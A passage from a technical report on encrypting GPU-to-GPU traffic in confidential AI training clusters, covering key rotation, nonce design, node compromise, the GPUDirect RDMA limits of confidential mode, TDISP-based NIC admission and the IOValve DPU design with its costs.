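| Higher cipher limit | 2³⁴·⁵ | 17 minutes |
| 48-bit counter | 2⁴⁸ | 133 days |
| 64-bit counter | 2⁶⁴ | 24,000 years |

The cipher limits are conservative, so exceeding one only slightly raises a very small risk, whereas repeating a nonce can expose data immediately. Even so, a training run that lasts for weeks will have to renew its keys many times, and it shouldn't have to stop each time.

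With IPsec, the two machines use their existing IKEv2 connection to agree on new keys, with fresh random numbers and optionally a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange. The receiver installs the new association before the sender starts using it, and the SPI in each packet identifies which key applies. The NIC has to request renewal early enough to allow for packets sent during the exchange, since the port can send another 244,000 if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds. According to NVIDIA's older guide, renewal is supported only after a set number of packets, not a set time or number of bytes. NICs that start together and send at the same rate would all reach that number together, so operators should vary it between NICs.

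In MACsec, the key server distributes a new session key when the 32-bit packet number reaches three-quarters of its range, which takes 132 seconds at full speed. A newer version of MACsec has 64-bit packet numbers.

With PSP, the NIC generates a new device key, usually once a day, and uses it for all new connections. It also keeps the previous key, and a bit in each packet shows which of the two applies. The NIC discards each device key at the second rotation after creating it, so a connection has between one and two days to get a new key. The software on a busy training link would have to request new keys much more often, because a single connection at full speed would send 2.1 trillion packets in a day, 87 times the higher cipher limit. It can do this without changing the device key.

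**TSS.** The manager can replace the domain key while traffic continues:

1. It sends every NIC a new key, labelled with the unused value of a one-bit association number.
2. Each NIC puts the key in its second slot and accepts packets under either key.
3. The NICs start sending with the new key, and their counters restart at zero.
4. After a transition period, the NICs reject packets that use the old key.

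A well-designed manager waits until every NIC has the new key before letting any of them send with it, because a NIC without the key would drop packets encrypted with it. There are only two slots, so the manager can't begin another rotation until the old key is out of use.

In cluster mode, NICs can also change their keys without the manager. Each packet carries a 48-bit counter, and the rekey value in the KDF is taken from the counter's upper bits. The receiver reads the same bits from the packet and derives the same key. The specification's example uses the top 16 bits, so each sender's key changes every 2³² packets. With the top 21 bits, it would change every 2²⁷ packets, or every 5.5 seconds at full speed.

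Someone who steals the domain key can recompute every key derived from it and decrypt past traffic, even if the keys were renewed automatically. IKEv2 with a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange protects past traffic, provided the machines delete their old secrets.

Direct mode has no automatic key renewal and is a poor choice for large groups. The specification requires each sender to count its own packets, but the cipher limit applies to everything all senders encrypt under a key. If 24,576 NICs sent at full speed under a single key, together they would pass even the higher limit in 0.04 seconds.

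The specification recommends that a NIC warn the manager as it approaches its configured limit, and requires the NIC to drop packets once it reaches that limit. The training run may therefore stop if the manager is unreachable for too long. Two machines using IKEv2 can renew their keys without a central service.

### Keeping nonces unique in a group

Pairwise schemes use a different key for each direction, so it doesn't matter if two machines have the same counter value. Members of a group that encrypt under one key need another way to keep their nonces apart. TSS normally builds the 96-bit nonce from three parts:

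source identifier (32 bits) ‖ epoch (16 bits) ‖ counter (48 bits).

The source identifier keeps the members' nonces apart, provided the manager never gives two NICs the same one under the same key.

IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, which is too long to fit in the nonce. If the packet contains no separate source identifier, the nonce starts with the domain number instead, so two senders can produce the same nonce. Cluster mode makes this safe by including the full address in the key derivation, which gives the two senders different keys. The specification rules out direct mode in this case.

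The epoch prevents nonce reuse after a restart. A NIC that loses power may also lose its counter, and restarting from zero under the same key would repeat earlier nonces. The NIC must therefore get a new epoch from the manager before it sends anything, unless it has stored the counter safely. The new epoch changes the nonce and, in cluster mode, the key as well. Receivers can also reject packets from old epochs, which limits how long an attacker can replay them.

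A fast NIC may run several encryption engines at once, and they mustn't issue the same counter value either. Xia and colleagues require any final version of their scheme to include rules to prevent this.

TSS also combines the nonce with a secret mask before using it. According to Hoefler and colleagues, this counters attacks that rely on a fixed nonce. Without the mask, an attacker could collect packets with the same nonce under many keys and test each guessed key against all of them at once.

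### What one compromised node exposes

If the cluster uses IPsec or PSP, an attacker who extracts all the keys from one of its 24,576 NICs can read and forge traffic between that NIC and its peers, which is at most 24,575 of the 302 million NIC pairs. The compromised machine already handled this data. With MACsec, the attacker can use the stolen key on only one cable.

If all 24,576 nodes share a single TSS domain, an attacker who gets the domain key from one node can decrypt the traffic of all 302 million pairs and forge packets from any sender. To decrypt traffic, the attacker also has to capture the packets, which a cloud operator can do at the switches. This makes a group key particularly risky in confidential computing. One node normally holds only a slice of the model, but its domain key would let the operator read the gradients and activations for every other slice. The operator could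 attack whichever node was easiest, and could also decrypt recorded traffic back to the last change of the domain key.

Smaller domains reduce the damage. Suppose the run has 192 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs. Gradients travel among the 192 GPUs that hold the same slice, and activations among the 128 GPUs of one copy. The manager could create 128 domains for gradients and 192 for activations, with each NIC belonging to one of each kind. A compromised NIC would then expose

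192 × 191 / 2 + 128 × 127 / 2 = 26,464 pairs,

or less than 0.01% of the total. Pairwise keys would still be safer, exposing at most 191 + 127 = 318 pairs. The TSS specification's own examples put at least one whole job in each domain, so the training software would have to support this split.

No method of distributing keys stops a compromised node from sending false gradients under its own name. Its neighbours would add them to the sum as usual.

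### Replacing a node during a run

When a server with eight GPUs fails, the training run usually stops until a spare server replaces it and loads the last checkpoint. The spare needs keys, and the failed server's keys should stop working, especially if an attack may have caused the failure.

When a spare server replaces an old one under IKEv2, the peers delete their associations with the old server and negotiate new ones with the spare. With 8 NICs and 67 peers per NIC, this takes 8 × 67 = 536 negotiations, and all other pairs keep their keys. If the old server may be compromised, the certificate authority also has to revoke its certificate, or the old server could negotiate new associations. With MACsec, only the ports on the spare server's cables need new keys.

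PSP makes it easy to add a node, because the node's peers just issue new keys. Removing one is harder, because the receiving NIC stores no list of valid keys and so can't delete just one. Packets from the removed node will still decrypt correctly. On Linux, the software checks whether the SPI belongs to the TCP connection and drops the packet if it doesn't. An RDMA NIC would need a similar check. Otherwise the receiver would have to replace its device key twice, which would force all its other senders to obtain new keys.

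With TSS, the manager has to change the key for the whole group, either by rotating it or by moving the remaining members to a new domain. For a single domain, that means delivering a key to the 24,568 remaining NICs and the eight new ones, which would take about 2.5 seconds at 10,000 deliveries a second. The new key must be random, and the manager has to send it to each NIC over a separately protected channel, because the removed server could read a new key encrypted under the old one.

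The manager could save time by giving the spare the existing key, but this has three drawbacks. The removed server could still decrypt the job's traffic. The spare could decrypt any traffic recorded since the last rotation. The spare could also repeat nonces that the old server had already used with the same key. This would happen if the spare took over the failed server's IP address, the domain used addresses as identifiers, and the manager didn't change the epoch, because the spare's counter would start at zero. Rotating the domain key once, after removing the old server and before the spare sends anything, avoids all three problems.

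Smaller domains also reduce the number of key deliveries needed to replace a server. In the run with 192 copies, a server whose eight GPUs belong to the same copy is in one activation domain and eight gradient domains. Replacing it takes 128 + 8 × 192 = 1,664 key deliveries instead of 24,576.

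## Why can a confidential GPU not send directly through the network card, and what would allow it?

Once two NICs have their keys, they can encrypt gradients so that no switch between them can read them. But the sending NIC receives the gradients from the GPU in plaintext, and in a rented cluster the operator installs that NIC and can load its firmware and set its forwarding rules.

A confidential cluster therefore has to either encrypt the data before it reaches the NIC, or verify the NIC and bring it inside the protected boundary. So far, confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs has allowed only the first option, which is slow. The second option requires matching support in the CPU, GPU, NIC and their drivers. As of December 2026, no combination of the four appears to have documented support for it.

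### Why confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA

In an ordinary server, a kernel module gives the NIC direct read and write access to GPU memory, as NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes. A confidential GPU's firewall blocks that access. Data leaves the GPU's protected memory only through its copy engines, which encrypt the data with AES-GCM. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the driver in the confidential VM and the firmware in the GPU agree on the key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The NIC takes no part in this exchange, so it doesn't get the key. Forwarding the ciphertext unchanged wouldn't help, because the remote GPU shares a different key with its own VM.

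The GPU couldn't safely make a simple exception for the NIC. A PCIe request includes a number that identifies the sending device, but on an unencrypted bus an attacker with a probe can forge that number. The GPU couldn't tell the tenant's NIC from a device that the operator had added to copy the weights.

Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing and don't include it among the features that a future release might enable. The notes also rule out registering CPU memory for fast direct access by the GPU. In the confidential mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the GPUs can exchange data over NVLink but not over PCIe.

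Asad and Grunseid (2026) reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the block was still in place on the B200 in mid-2026.

### The detour through the CPU

Without GPUDirect RDMA, a gradient has to pass through the CPUs of both servers. If the customer doesn't trust the NIC, one transfer runs as follows:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the chunk with the key it shares with its VM and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer in shared CPU memory.
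2. The driver in the VM decrypts the chunk into the VM's private memory.
3. Software in the VM encrypts it again, with a key it shares with the remote VM, and puts the result in another shared buffer.
4. The NIC reads this ciphertext and sends it.
5. The remote NIC writes the ciphertext to shared memory on its own server.
6. The remote VM decrypts the chunk into private memory.
7. The remote driver encrypts it for its own GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer.
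8. The remote GPU fetches the chunk, decrypts it and adds its own values.

The operator sees only ciphertext in the shared buffers, on the PCIe bus and in the NIC. But each chunk goes through AES-GCM six times, and CPUs do four of those passes.

The NIC's cipher circuit can't replace step 3. A NIC outside the trust boundary can read only shared memory, so the VM would have to put plaintext there, where the operator could copy it. The NIC's encryption would then protect the data from the switches but not from whoever controls the server.

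### How fast the detour can be

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the path between the CPU and the GPU on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They compared runs with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

The speed depended strongly on the transfer size:

| Transfer size | Speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
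| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

Large transfers reached about 10 GB/s, limited by software encryption on the CPU, which used about 77% of one core during the largest transfers. One core of this Xeon can encrypt up to 13.9 GB/s with AES-256-GCM, and the driver handles each GPU's secure session in a single thread.

Adding threads made no difference or slowed the transfers down. One thread sent 10.2 GB/s to the GPU and received 10.7 GB/s from it, while 16 threads sent 5.4 GB/s and received 9.8 GB/s. Using more GPUs raises the total because each GPU has its own session. If all eight GPUs reached 10 GB/s at once, the server would move 80 GB/s.

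In another test in the same paper, transfers to the GPU reached only 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s with confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid don't explain why the two confidential results differ. The 10 GB/s figure is therefore closer to a best case than a guaranteed speed.

The table below compares this best case with current network speeds, using the 448 MB that each GPU sends in the earlier ring example:

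| Network speed per GPU | In GB/s | Share usable at 10 GB/s | Time to send 448 MB at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 50 | 20% | 9 ms |
| 800 Gb/s | 100 | 10% | 4.5 ms |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 200 | 5% | 2.2 ms |

At 10 GB/s, the same data takes 45 ms. B200 servers typically have one 400 Gb/s port per GPU, so the first row is the fairest comparison for this hardware.

A real exchange would probably be slower still. NCCL's chunks of up to 512 KiB fall between the transfer sizes that reached 4.93 and 7.21 GB/s. At those speeds, moving a 512 KiB chunk between the GPU and the CPU takes 70 to 110 microseconds, compared with about 5 microseconds to send it through an 800 Gb/s port. A ring all-reduce also sends and receives at the same time, and both directions may have to share the one encryption thread. The software must then encrypt the data again for the network.

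These are estimates, because Asad and Grunseid ran all their tests, including the training tests, inside one machine and didn't measure transfers between servers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also covers only one server. It reports up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode for inference, during which the weights stay on the GPUs and little data passes through the CPU. NVIDIA names lower CPU–GPU bandwidth as one of the two main sources of slowdown, and a training run that sent its gradients through the CPU would depend heavily on that bandwidth.

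Spreading the encryption over more threads would raise the speed, but it wouldn't solve the problem because it would take too many CPU cores. To keep a 50 GB/s port busy in both directions, the CPU has to make two passes over the outgoing data and two over the incoming data for each GPU, each at 50 GB/s. At 13.9 GB/s per core, that takes about 14 cores per GPU, or 115 of the test server's 128 cores for all eight GPUs. With 100 GB/s ports, the total would be 230 cores.

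### Bringing the NIC inside the boundary

The alternative is to make the NIC trustworthy enough to receive plaintext. This takes three standards: SPDM identifies the device, IDE encrypts its PCIe traffic, and TDISP controls its admission to the VM. Intel CPUs support this through TDX Connect, and AMD CPUs through SEV-TIO. In both designs, a security manager that the hypervisor can't alter acts for the VM. Intel's is the TDX module, and AMD's is firmware on a separate security processor.

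Admission runs as follows:

1. **Identify the card.** The security manager opens an SPDM session with the NIC. The NIC returns a certificate chain and signed measurements of its firmware, and the two agree on session keys.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The manager generates IDE keys, sends them to the NIC through the SPDM session and installs the same keys in the CPU's PCIe port. Hardware at both ends now encrypts and authenticates the PCIe packets.
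3. **Lock the configuration.** The hypervisor assigns one of the NIC's interfaces to the VM, and the manager asks the NIC to lock it. The NIC freezes the settings that determine how the interface uses memory and returns a random number.
4. **Inspect it.** The VM reads the certificates, the measurements and a report on the locked interface. It can check them itself or send them to a remote verifier.
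5. **Start it.** If the VM accepts the NIC, the manager sends a start request containing the random number, which ties the request to this particular lock. The CPU then lets the NIC access the VM's private memory.
6. **Stop on changes.** If someone alters a locked setting or the encrypted link fails, the interface enters an error state and has to protect the VM's data. The VM must repeat the admission before using it again.

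The operator's hypervisor still assigns the device and can take it away, but it can't reconfigure the device unnoticed while the VM is using it.

A GPU can join the VM in the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP and IDE as a faster alternative to bounce buffers, because they let the GPU reach the VM's memory without copying or encryption in software.

Unlike a GPU, a NIC also has a port to the outside. TDISP governs how the card connects to the VM, but it doesn't define the rules for which outgoing packets the card encrypts. The card sends RDMA traffic in plaintext if no rule matches it. The NIC's maker would have to ensure that only the VM can change those rules and the keys, or that the card reports every change to the VM. Otherwise, the VM could verify that the card is genuine and have an encrypted PCIe link to it, but its gradients could still leave the server unprotected.

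The customer would also have to trust the NIC's firmware. Measurements show which firmware is running, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities.

### Sending directly from the GPU to the NIC

Admitting both devices doesn't automatically restore GPUDirect RDMA. In the simplest arrangement, the GPU writes to the VM's private memory and the NIC reads from there. This removes all four software encryption passes, but the data still goes through CPU memory.

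That is too much data for CPU memory when eight GPUs communicate at full speed. Each byte enters and leaves CPU memory once, so a GPU that sends 50 GB/s and receives 50 GB/s uses 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Eight GPUs would need 1,600 GB/s. A server with two such Xeons has about 820 GB/s in theory, although the processors' caches might absorb some of the traffic. To run at full network speed, the GPU and NIC therefore need a direct path, as they have in an ordinary server.

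A PCIe switch often connects the GPU and the NIC, and it can forward packets between them without involving the CPU. IDE can protect each link on this direct path separately, but the data is then in plaintext inside the switch. IDE can also run end to end through the switch, which keeps the data encrypted but leaves the routing information readable. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass IDE traffic through. For direct transfers, the switch must also pass it between the GPU and the NIC.

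The keys from the admission procedure aren't enough either, because they only encrypt traffic between each device and the CPU. With only those keys, packets between the GPU and NIC have to travel up to the CPU's PCIe port, which decrypts and re-encrypts them. To keep traffic below the switch, the security manager has to give the two devices a common IDE key. TDISP has a message for attaching such a direct stream to a locked interface, but the manager, GPU and NIC all have to implement it.

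The common key also solves the problem of forged device numbers. The GPU accepts a request only if its authentication tag is valid, and only the tenant's verified NIC has the key to compute that tag.

A program in a VM doesn't use physical memory addresses. Normally the IOMMU, a unit in the CPU, translates the addresses in a device's requests and blocks requests for memory the device isn't allowed to use. Packets that go straight from the NIC to the GPU don't pass through the IOMMU.

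With PCIe's Address Translation Services (ATS), the NIC requests a translation from the IOMMU in advance and stores it. The NIC then marks its packets as already translated, and the switch can send them directly to the GPU. This is safe only if the NIC uses this mark correctly, because a malicious card could mark any address as translated. The NIC must also delete stored translations when the VM releases the memory. Verified firmware is some evidence that the card does both.

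On non-confidential systems, direct transfers between Blackwell GPUs and ConnectX-8 NICs require a patched Linux kernel, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells administrators to change the access control settings that determine whether PCIe devices can reach each other directly. In its example, the NIC has two PCIe addresses, one for the function that programs use to control it and one, in the same PCIe domain as the GPU, for the function that copies the data. TDISP locks each interface separately, so a confidential VM would probably have to verify and admit both. Locking only the control function would leave the function that handles the gradients unprotected.

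The link between the Blackwell GPU and the ConnectX-8 should have enough bandwidth for the encrypted stream, though with little to spare. It has 16 lanes of PCIe Gen6, or 128 GB/s in each direction before overhead. If each PCIe packet carries 256 bytes of data, PCIe's headers and error correction reduce this to about 111 GB/s. IDE adds up to 16 bytes per packet, which leaves about 105 GB/s. An 800 Gb/s NIC using PSP needs 97 GB/s.

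### What works together in late 2026

The CPU and GPU makers have released parts of this design, but the public documentation doesn't show a complete system.

| Component | What it supports | What is missing or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | A supported server that admits both a GPU and a NIC through TDX Connect or SEV-TIO |
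| GPU | Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell; TDISP and IDE planned for B100 and B200 | Direct transfers to a NIC in confidential mode |
| NIC | Hardware encryption of packets; SPDM attestation reported for BlueField-4 | TDISP and IDE on ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 |
| Driver | Confidential mode on up to eight Blackwell GPUs | A release that permits GPUDirect RDMA in this mode |

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that Blackwell GPUs could use TDISP and IDE with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but also described this as a future capability. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were still using bounce buffers with NVIDIA driver 595.71.05. They expect GPUDirect RDMA to be possible on a platform that supports TDISP for both the GPU and the NIC, but say the hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for the system they tested. NVIDIA used the same driver version for its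 tests on B300 GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists GPU models, firmware, driver versions and confidential modes, but has no column for NICs. A customer therefore can't learn from the matrix, or from "supports confidential computing" on a GPU's datasheet, which NIC, if any, could join the trust boundary.

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a product that might change the problem, on 21 October 2026. Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets AI developers run sensitive work on cloud companies' dedicated servers. NVIDIA says the customer operates and verifies the whole server, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

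With no hypervisor under the operator's control, the customer's own software could configure the NIC. But the operator would still have physical access to the PCIe bus and might be able to change the NIC's firmware, so verification and link encryption would remain necessary. NVIDIA's product page doesn't mention NICs or whether GPUDirect RDMA works in this mode.

### Does Vera Rubin's protection reach the network cards?

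NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing from a single server to a rack. NVIDIA describes a unified security domain that spans 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and "interconnects". It names NVLink, which is encrypted, and NVLink-C2C, which joins each CPU to its GPUs, but not the NICs. NVIDIA also says more broadly that the protection extends "across the full rack-scale platform", which may or may not include the NICs.

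NVIDIA puts four GPUs, eight ConnectX-9 NICs and one BlueField-4 in each of the rack's 18 compute trays. The rack therefore has 144 ConnectX-9 NICs, one for each 800 Gb/s link that carries training traffic between racks.

The documented protection therefore extends only to NVLink. It covers tensor parallelism and other exchanges within the rack, and could cover a whole training run on 72 GPUs. A run on 24,576 GPUs would need at least 342 racks, and all traffic between them would have to pass through network cards whose status is unknown.

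Even so, Vera Rubin may make the detour faster. Its CPU and GPU exchange data over NVLink-C2C, whereas those in a B200 server use PCIe with software encryption. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin design allows nearly normal performance. If the CPU no longer has to encrypt data for the GPU in software, the 10 GB/s limit shouldn't apply.

The VM would still have to encrypt the data before giving it to an untrusted NIC. Each Vera CPU serves two GPUs, which can together send 400 GB/s and receive 400 GB/s. If a Vera core were as fast as a core of the Xeon that Asad and Grunseid tested, the CPU would need about 29 cores to encrypt and another 29 to decrypt. No one has published a measurement of how fast this would be.

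### BlueField Astra and the provider's control

Vera Rubin also gives the cloud provider more control over the NICs through BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in January 2026. Astra is mainly for providers that rent out whole servers without a hypervisor. The tenant of such a server controls the operating system and could normally reconfigure the NICs, which might let it interfere with other tenants.

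Astra prevents this by connecting each ConnectX-9 directly to the tray's BlueField-4, a DPU that runs the provider's software on its own processor. The provider uses the DPU to program, configure and monitor the NICs. The tenant can send and receive data through them but can't access their management functions. The DPU also runs NVIDIA's software for virtual switching and for monitoring the system from outside the tenant's control.

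This is a sensible way to protect a provider and its customers from a malicious tenant. In confidential computing, however, the provider is one of the adversaries. If the ConnectX-9 encrypts the gradients, the customer needs to know whether the DPU can:

- read the keys or the plaintext in the card's memory;
- remove the rule that sends RDMA traffic through the cipher circuit;
- copy incoming packets after the card has decrypted them;
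- replace the card's firmware during a run.

NVIDIA's description of Astra answers none of these questions. It doesn't mention confidential computing, TDISP or attestation.

A provider can control the network without seeing the tenant's data. It needs to set addresses, routes and bandwidth limits, and to keep tenants apart. It can do this with the headers that IPsec and PSP leave readable. The card could let the DPU manage encrypted packets while allowing only the tenant's VM to install keys and decide what to encrypt. The hardware would have to enforce this division, and the card's attestation report would have to show that it was in force.

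Attesting the DPU alone would be less useful. Converge Digest's *nvidia launches bluefield 4 dpu* reports that BlueField-4 supports device attestation through SPDM 1.1. But the provider's programs run on top of the attested firmware and can change the NICs' settings. The customer would need measurements of those programs too, and a way to judge whether they were safe.

With Astra, the provider could still manage a server's NICs from the DPU even if a Confidential Bare Metal customer verified and controlled all the software on the server's CPUs. NVIDIA's descriptions of the two products don't cover how they would work together. Until NVIDIA documents which functions the provider can access, customers should treat the ConnectX-9 as part of the untrusted network and encrypt their data before it reaches the card.

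## Could a separate DPU or the GPU itself do the encryption?

A customer who can't admit the provider's NIC to a confidential VM has two alternatives to encrypting everything on the CPU. The customer can rent whole servers and put a DPU they control between each server and the network. Researchers have built this version and tested it at 100 Gb/s. The GPU could also encrypt its data before any network card reads it, but this approach is less advanced because NVIDIA's GPUs can't yet encrypt data for a GPU in another rack.

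### IOValve: a DPU that guards the server

A confidential VM protects the customer's software from the operator, but it doesn't stop that software from sending data out. A training job runs a lot of code that the customer didn't write, including PyTorch, NCCL and the GPU drivers, and any of it could contain a backdoor. IOValve, built by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research, therefore treats the software on the server as untrusted, along with the cloud provider's software and switches. It is designed only to keep the data secret, not to protect the results from tampering or keep the job running.

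A BlueField-3 DPU enforces all the rules, working as a separate computer attached to the server. It must be the server's only network device, serve a single customer and ignore configuration commands from the server. The design sets up a server as follows:

1. The DPU boots a small Linux system, which receives a software image from the customer and restarts with it.
2. The customer checks the DPU's attestation report and sends it secret keys.
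3. The DPU resets the server and boots it with the customer's training software.
4. The DPU opens one permanent connection to each partner node that the customer has named. It blocks all other traffic, except to the customer's own premises.

Lee and colleagues rely on existing tools for the first three steps and don't evaluate them. Their own work is the data path:

1. A plugin for NCCL puts each message in a buffer in the server's memory.
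2. A program on the DPU polls this buffer and copies the message into the DPU's own memory.
3. At the next fixed interval, the DPU sends a block of fixed size, normally 256 KiB, to the partner DPU by RDMA. The card's hardware encrypts it with IPsec. The DPU pads short messages, and sends a dummy block if it has no message or the partner's buffer is full.
4. The partner DPU copies real messages to its server and discards the dummies.

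Someone watching the cable sees encrypted blocks of the same size at regular intervals, whatever the GPUs are doing.

Copying the data into the DPU's memory also prevents a timing leak. If the card read the server's memory directly, a malicious program could send a signal by flooding that memory with requests, which would slow the card and change the timing of its packets. In a test of this attack, the delay of ordinary RDMA rose by 44%, from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. With the data in the DPU's memory, the delay barely changed, from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

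### What packet timing and volume reveal

Encryption hides what packets contain but not their size, timing or endpoints, which reveal a good deal about a training run. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that diagnoses performance problems on a production training platform. The tool uses only records of network flows to identify the separate training jobs, determine how each job divides its model among GPUs, and reconstruct the timeline of its training steps. An operator could probably apply the same method to encrypted traffic, because IPsec and PSP leave IP addresses readable.

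An observer can also estimate the size of the model. If eight GPUs in a ring each send 448 MB per step, the gradient is 448 / 1.75 = 256 MB, which at two bytes per number means 128 million weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of data each GPU receives depends on the tokens in the batch, so the traffic might also reveal something about the training text.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes and timing to identify the topics of encrypted chatbot conversations with 28 language models, often almost perfectly. Training traffic should leak much less about the training text, because each step mixes many documents.

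Malicious software inside the server can leak more, because it can delay or resize messages to encode data. A program that leaked 1,000 bits a second could send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but would need about 500 years to send 2 TB of weights. Shaping the traffic, as IOValve does, therefore protects small secrets such as keys, passwords and short documents. A customer who trusts the training software and worries mainly about the weights has little need for traffic shaping.

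### What IOValve costs

Lee and colleagues connected two servers with a single 100 Gb/s cable. Each server had a BlueField-3 DPU and one NVIDIA P40, a 2016 GPU with 24 GB of memory. The GPUs and DPUs couldn't exchange data directly, so everything passed through the servers' memory. The baseline was standard NCCL with ordinary RDMA.

| Test | Result with IOValve |
|---|---|
| Network throughput | 16.8% to 39.1% lower |
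| Network latency | From 77% higher to 2.8 times as high |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2.1% to 4.1% more time |
| Llama 3 8B inference, at the best batch size | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
| Training a molecular model | 3.4% more time |
| Fine-tuning a molecular model | 5.1% more time |

The slowdown was greatest for small exchanges, because the DPU sends a full 256 KiB block even when the block is nearly empty. For exchanges below 2 MB, standard NCCL was up to about six times as fast.

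The applications slowed down much less than the network did, because the GPUs spent most of their time computing. If the network lost 28% of its throughput, the middle of the measured range, each transfer took 1.39 times as long. A 4.1% slowdown then implies that communication took about a tenth of the original running time, assuming it didn't overlap with computation.

### Would it work in a modern cluster?

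The 2–4% figure doesn't apply to a modern training cluster, where GPUs are much faster relative to the network. A P40 performs about 12 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and a B200 performs more than 2,000 trillion 16-bit ones, almost 200 times as many. Network speed per GPU has risen only four times, from 100 to 400 Gb/s. A job that spent a tenth of its time communicating on the old hardware would now spend over 80%, and the same loss of throughput would slow it by about a third. This calculation shows how much the old GPUs helped IOValve's results, but it isn't a forecast, because developers would use larger batches to avoid the slowdown.

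The fine-tuning test also sent unusually little data because it used QLoRA, which stores each weight in 4 bits and trains only a small set of added parameters. When GPUs each hold a slice of the model, they typically fetch the weights twice per training step and then sum the gradients, which takes about 6 bytes per weight with 16-bit numbers. QLoRA needs about 1 byte per weight because it fetches 4-bit weights and has almost no gradients to send.

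Several parts of the design would also have to change at higher speeds:

- **Waiting for replies.** The DPU waits for a partner to acknowledge one real message before sending it the next. A 256 KiB message takes 21 microseconds to send at 100 Gb/s. With a 7-microsecond wait, the link carries real data 75% of the time. At 800 Gb/s the message takes only 2.6 microseconds, and the share falls to 27%. Sending several messages before waiting would fix this.
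- **DPU memory.** All data enters and leaves the DPU's memory once, whether the DPU is sending or receiving it. At 400 Gb/s in both directions, this takes 4 × 50 = 200 GB/s. BlueField-3's memory can provide roughly 90 GB/s, although its caches might absorb some of the traffic.
- **Number of partners.** The DPU serves its partners in turn and sends dummy blocks to those with no real data. Suppose a server has two neighbours in a ring, two in a pipeline and seven that hold other experts. Each of these 11 partners gets 9% of the bandwidth, even when only one of them needs it.
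- **Number of DPUs.** A server with eight B200 GPUs has eight 400 Gb/s ports, so it would need about eight BlueField-3 cards. A Vera Rubin tray has one BlueField-4 for eight ConnectX-9 cards. Sending everything through the DPU at 800 Gb/s would leave one-eighth of the tray's 6.4 Tb/s.

The waiting and the partner schedule result from IOValve's traffic shaping. A customer who trusts the training software could drop the shaping and let the DPU's network hardware read GPU memory directly. IOValve doesn't use the GPU's confidential mode, so no firewall would block GPUDirect RDMA. The speed would then depend on the DPU's cipher circuit. This would be the quickest way to get high-bandwidth encrypted traffic, provided the customer accepts IOValve's assumption about the provider's hardware.

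### Trusting the provider's hardware

IOValve encrypts data only as it leaves the DPU. The weights and gradients are in plaintext in the server's memory, in the GPU and on the PCIe bus between them. Anyone who can attach a probe to that bus can read them, so the design depends on the provider's hardware being genuine and its buildings secure.

Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by considering who might attack. They don't count a large cloud company as an attacker, because it would risk its business by stealing from customers. Its thousands of developers and administrators are a real threat, but most work remotely. The few on site work under cameras and guards, and can reach only one data center. Outside hackers have no physical access.

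This is reasonable for a company fine-tuning a model on business records, but less so for a developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars, because a government could compel the provider to cooperate or pay a technician to install a probe. IOValve also excludes simpler physical changes from its threat model, such as adding a second network card. A conventional confidential VM offers more protection here because it encrypts the CPU's memory and its traffic with the GPU.

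IOValve would also require providers to hand over control of the DPU and enforce their own rules in the switches instead. Providers normally keep that control, as they do with NVIDIA's Astra.

A tamper-evident enclosure could make up for some of the missing physical protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose one in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, though its purpose is to let AI developers prove what they are using their chips for. In their design, a guard device sits on the only data path into an accelerator and encrypts what leaves the enclosure. They suggest modifying the NIC to serve as the guard. They think a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

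A DPU can also join the trust boundary of a confidential VM instead of replacing it. *sNVMe-oF* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) does this for storage. The VM attests a service on its local BlueField-3, and that service attests its counterparts on the storage servers. The prototype lost as little as 2% of performance, including in an AI training test. However, it protected data moving to and from disks, and moving gradients between GPUs takes much more bandwidth.

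### Encryption by the GPU

If the GPU encrypts its own data, neither the NIC nor the PCIe bus needs to be trustworthy. A transfer would work like this:

1. The GPU encrypts a chunk of the gradient in its protected memory. It writes the ciphertext, nonce and tag to a separate buffer that the NIC can read.
2. The NIC sends the buffer by ordinary RDMA, without holding any key.
3. The remote NIC writes it to a buffer reserved for ciphertext.
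4. The remote GPU checks the tag, decrypts the chunk into protected memory and adds its own values.

The ciphertext buffers could be in GPU memory if NVIDIA opened a small unprotected area of it to the NIC. Otherwise they would have to be in shared CPU memory.

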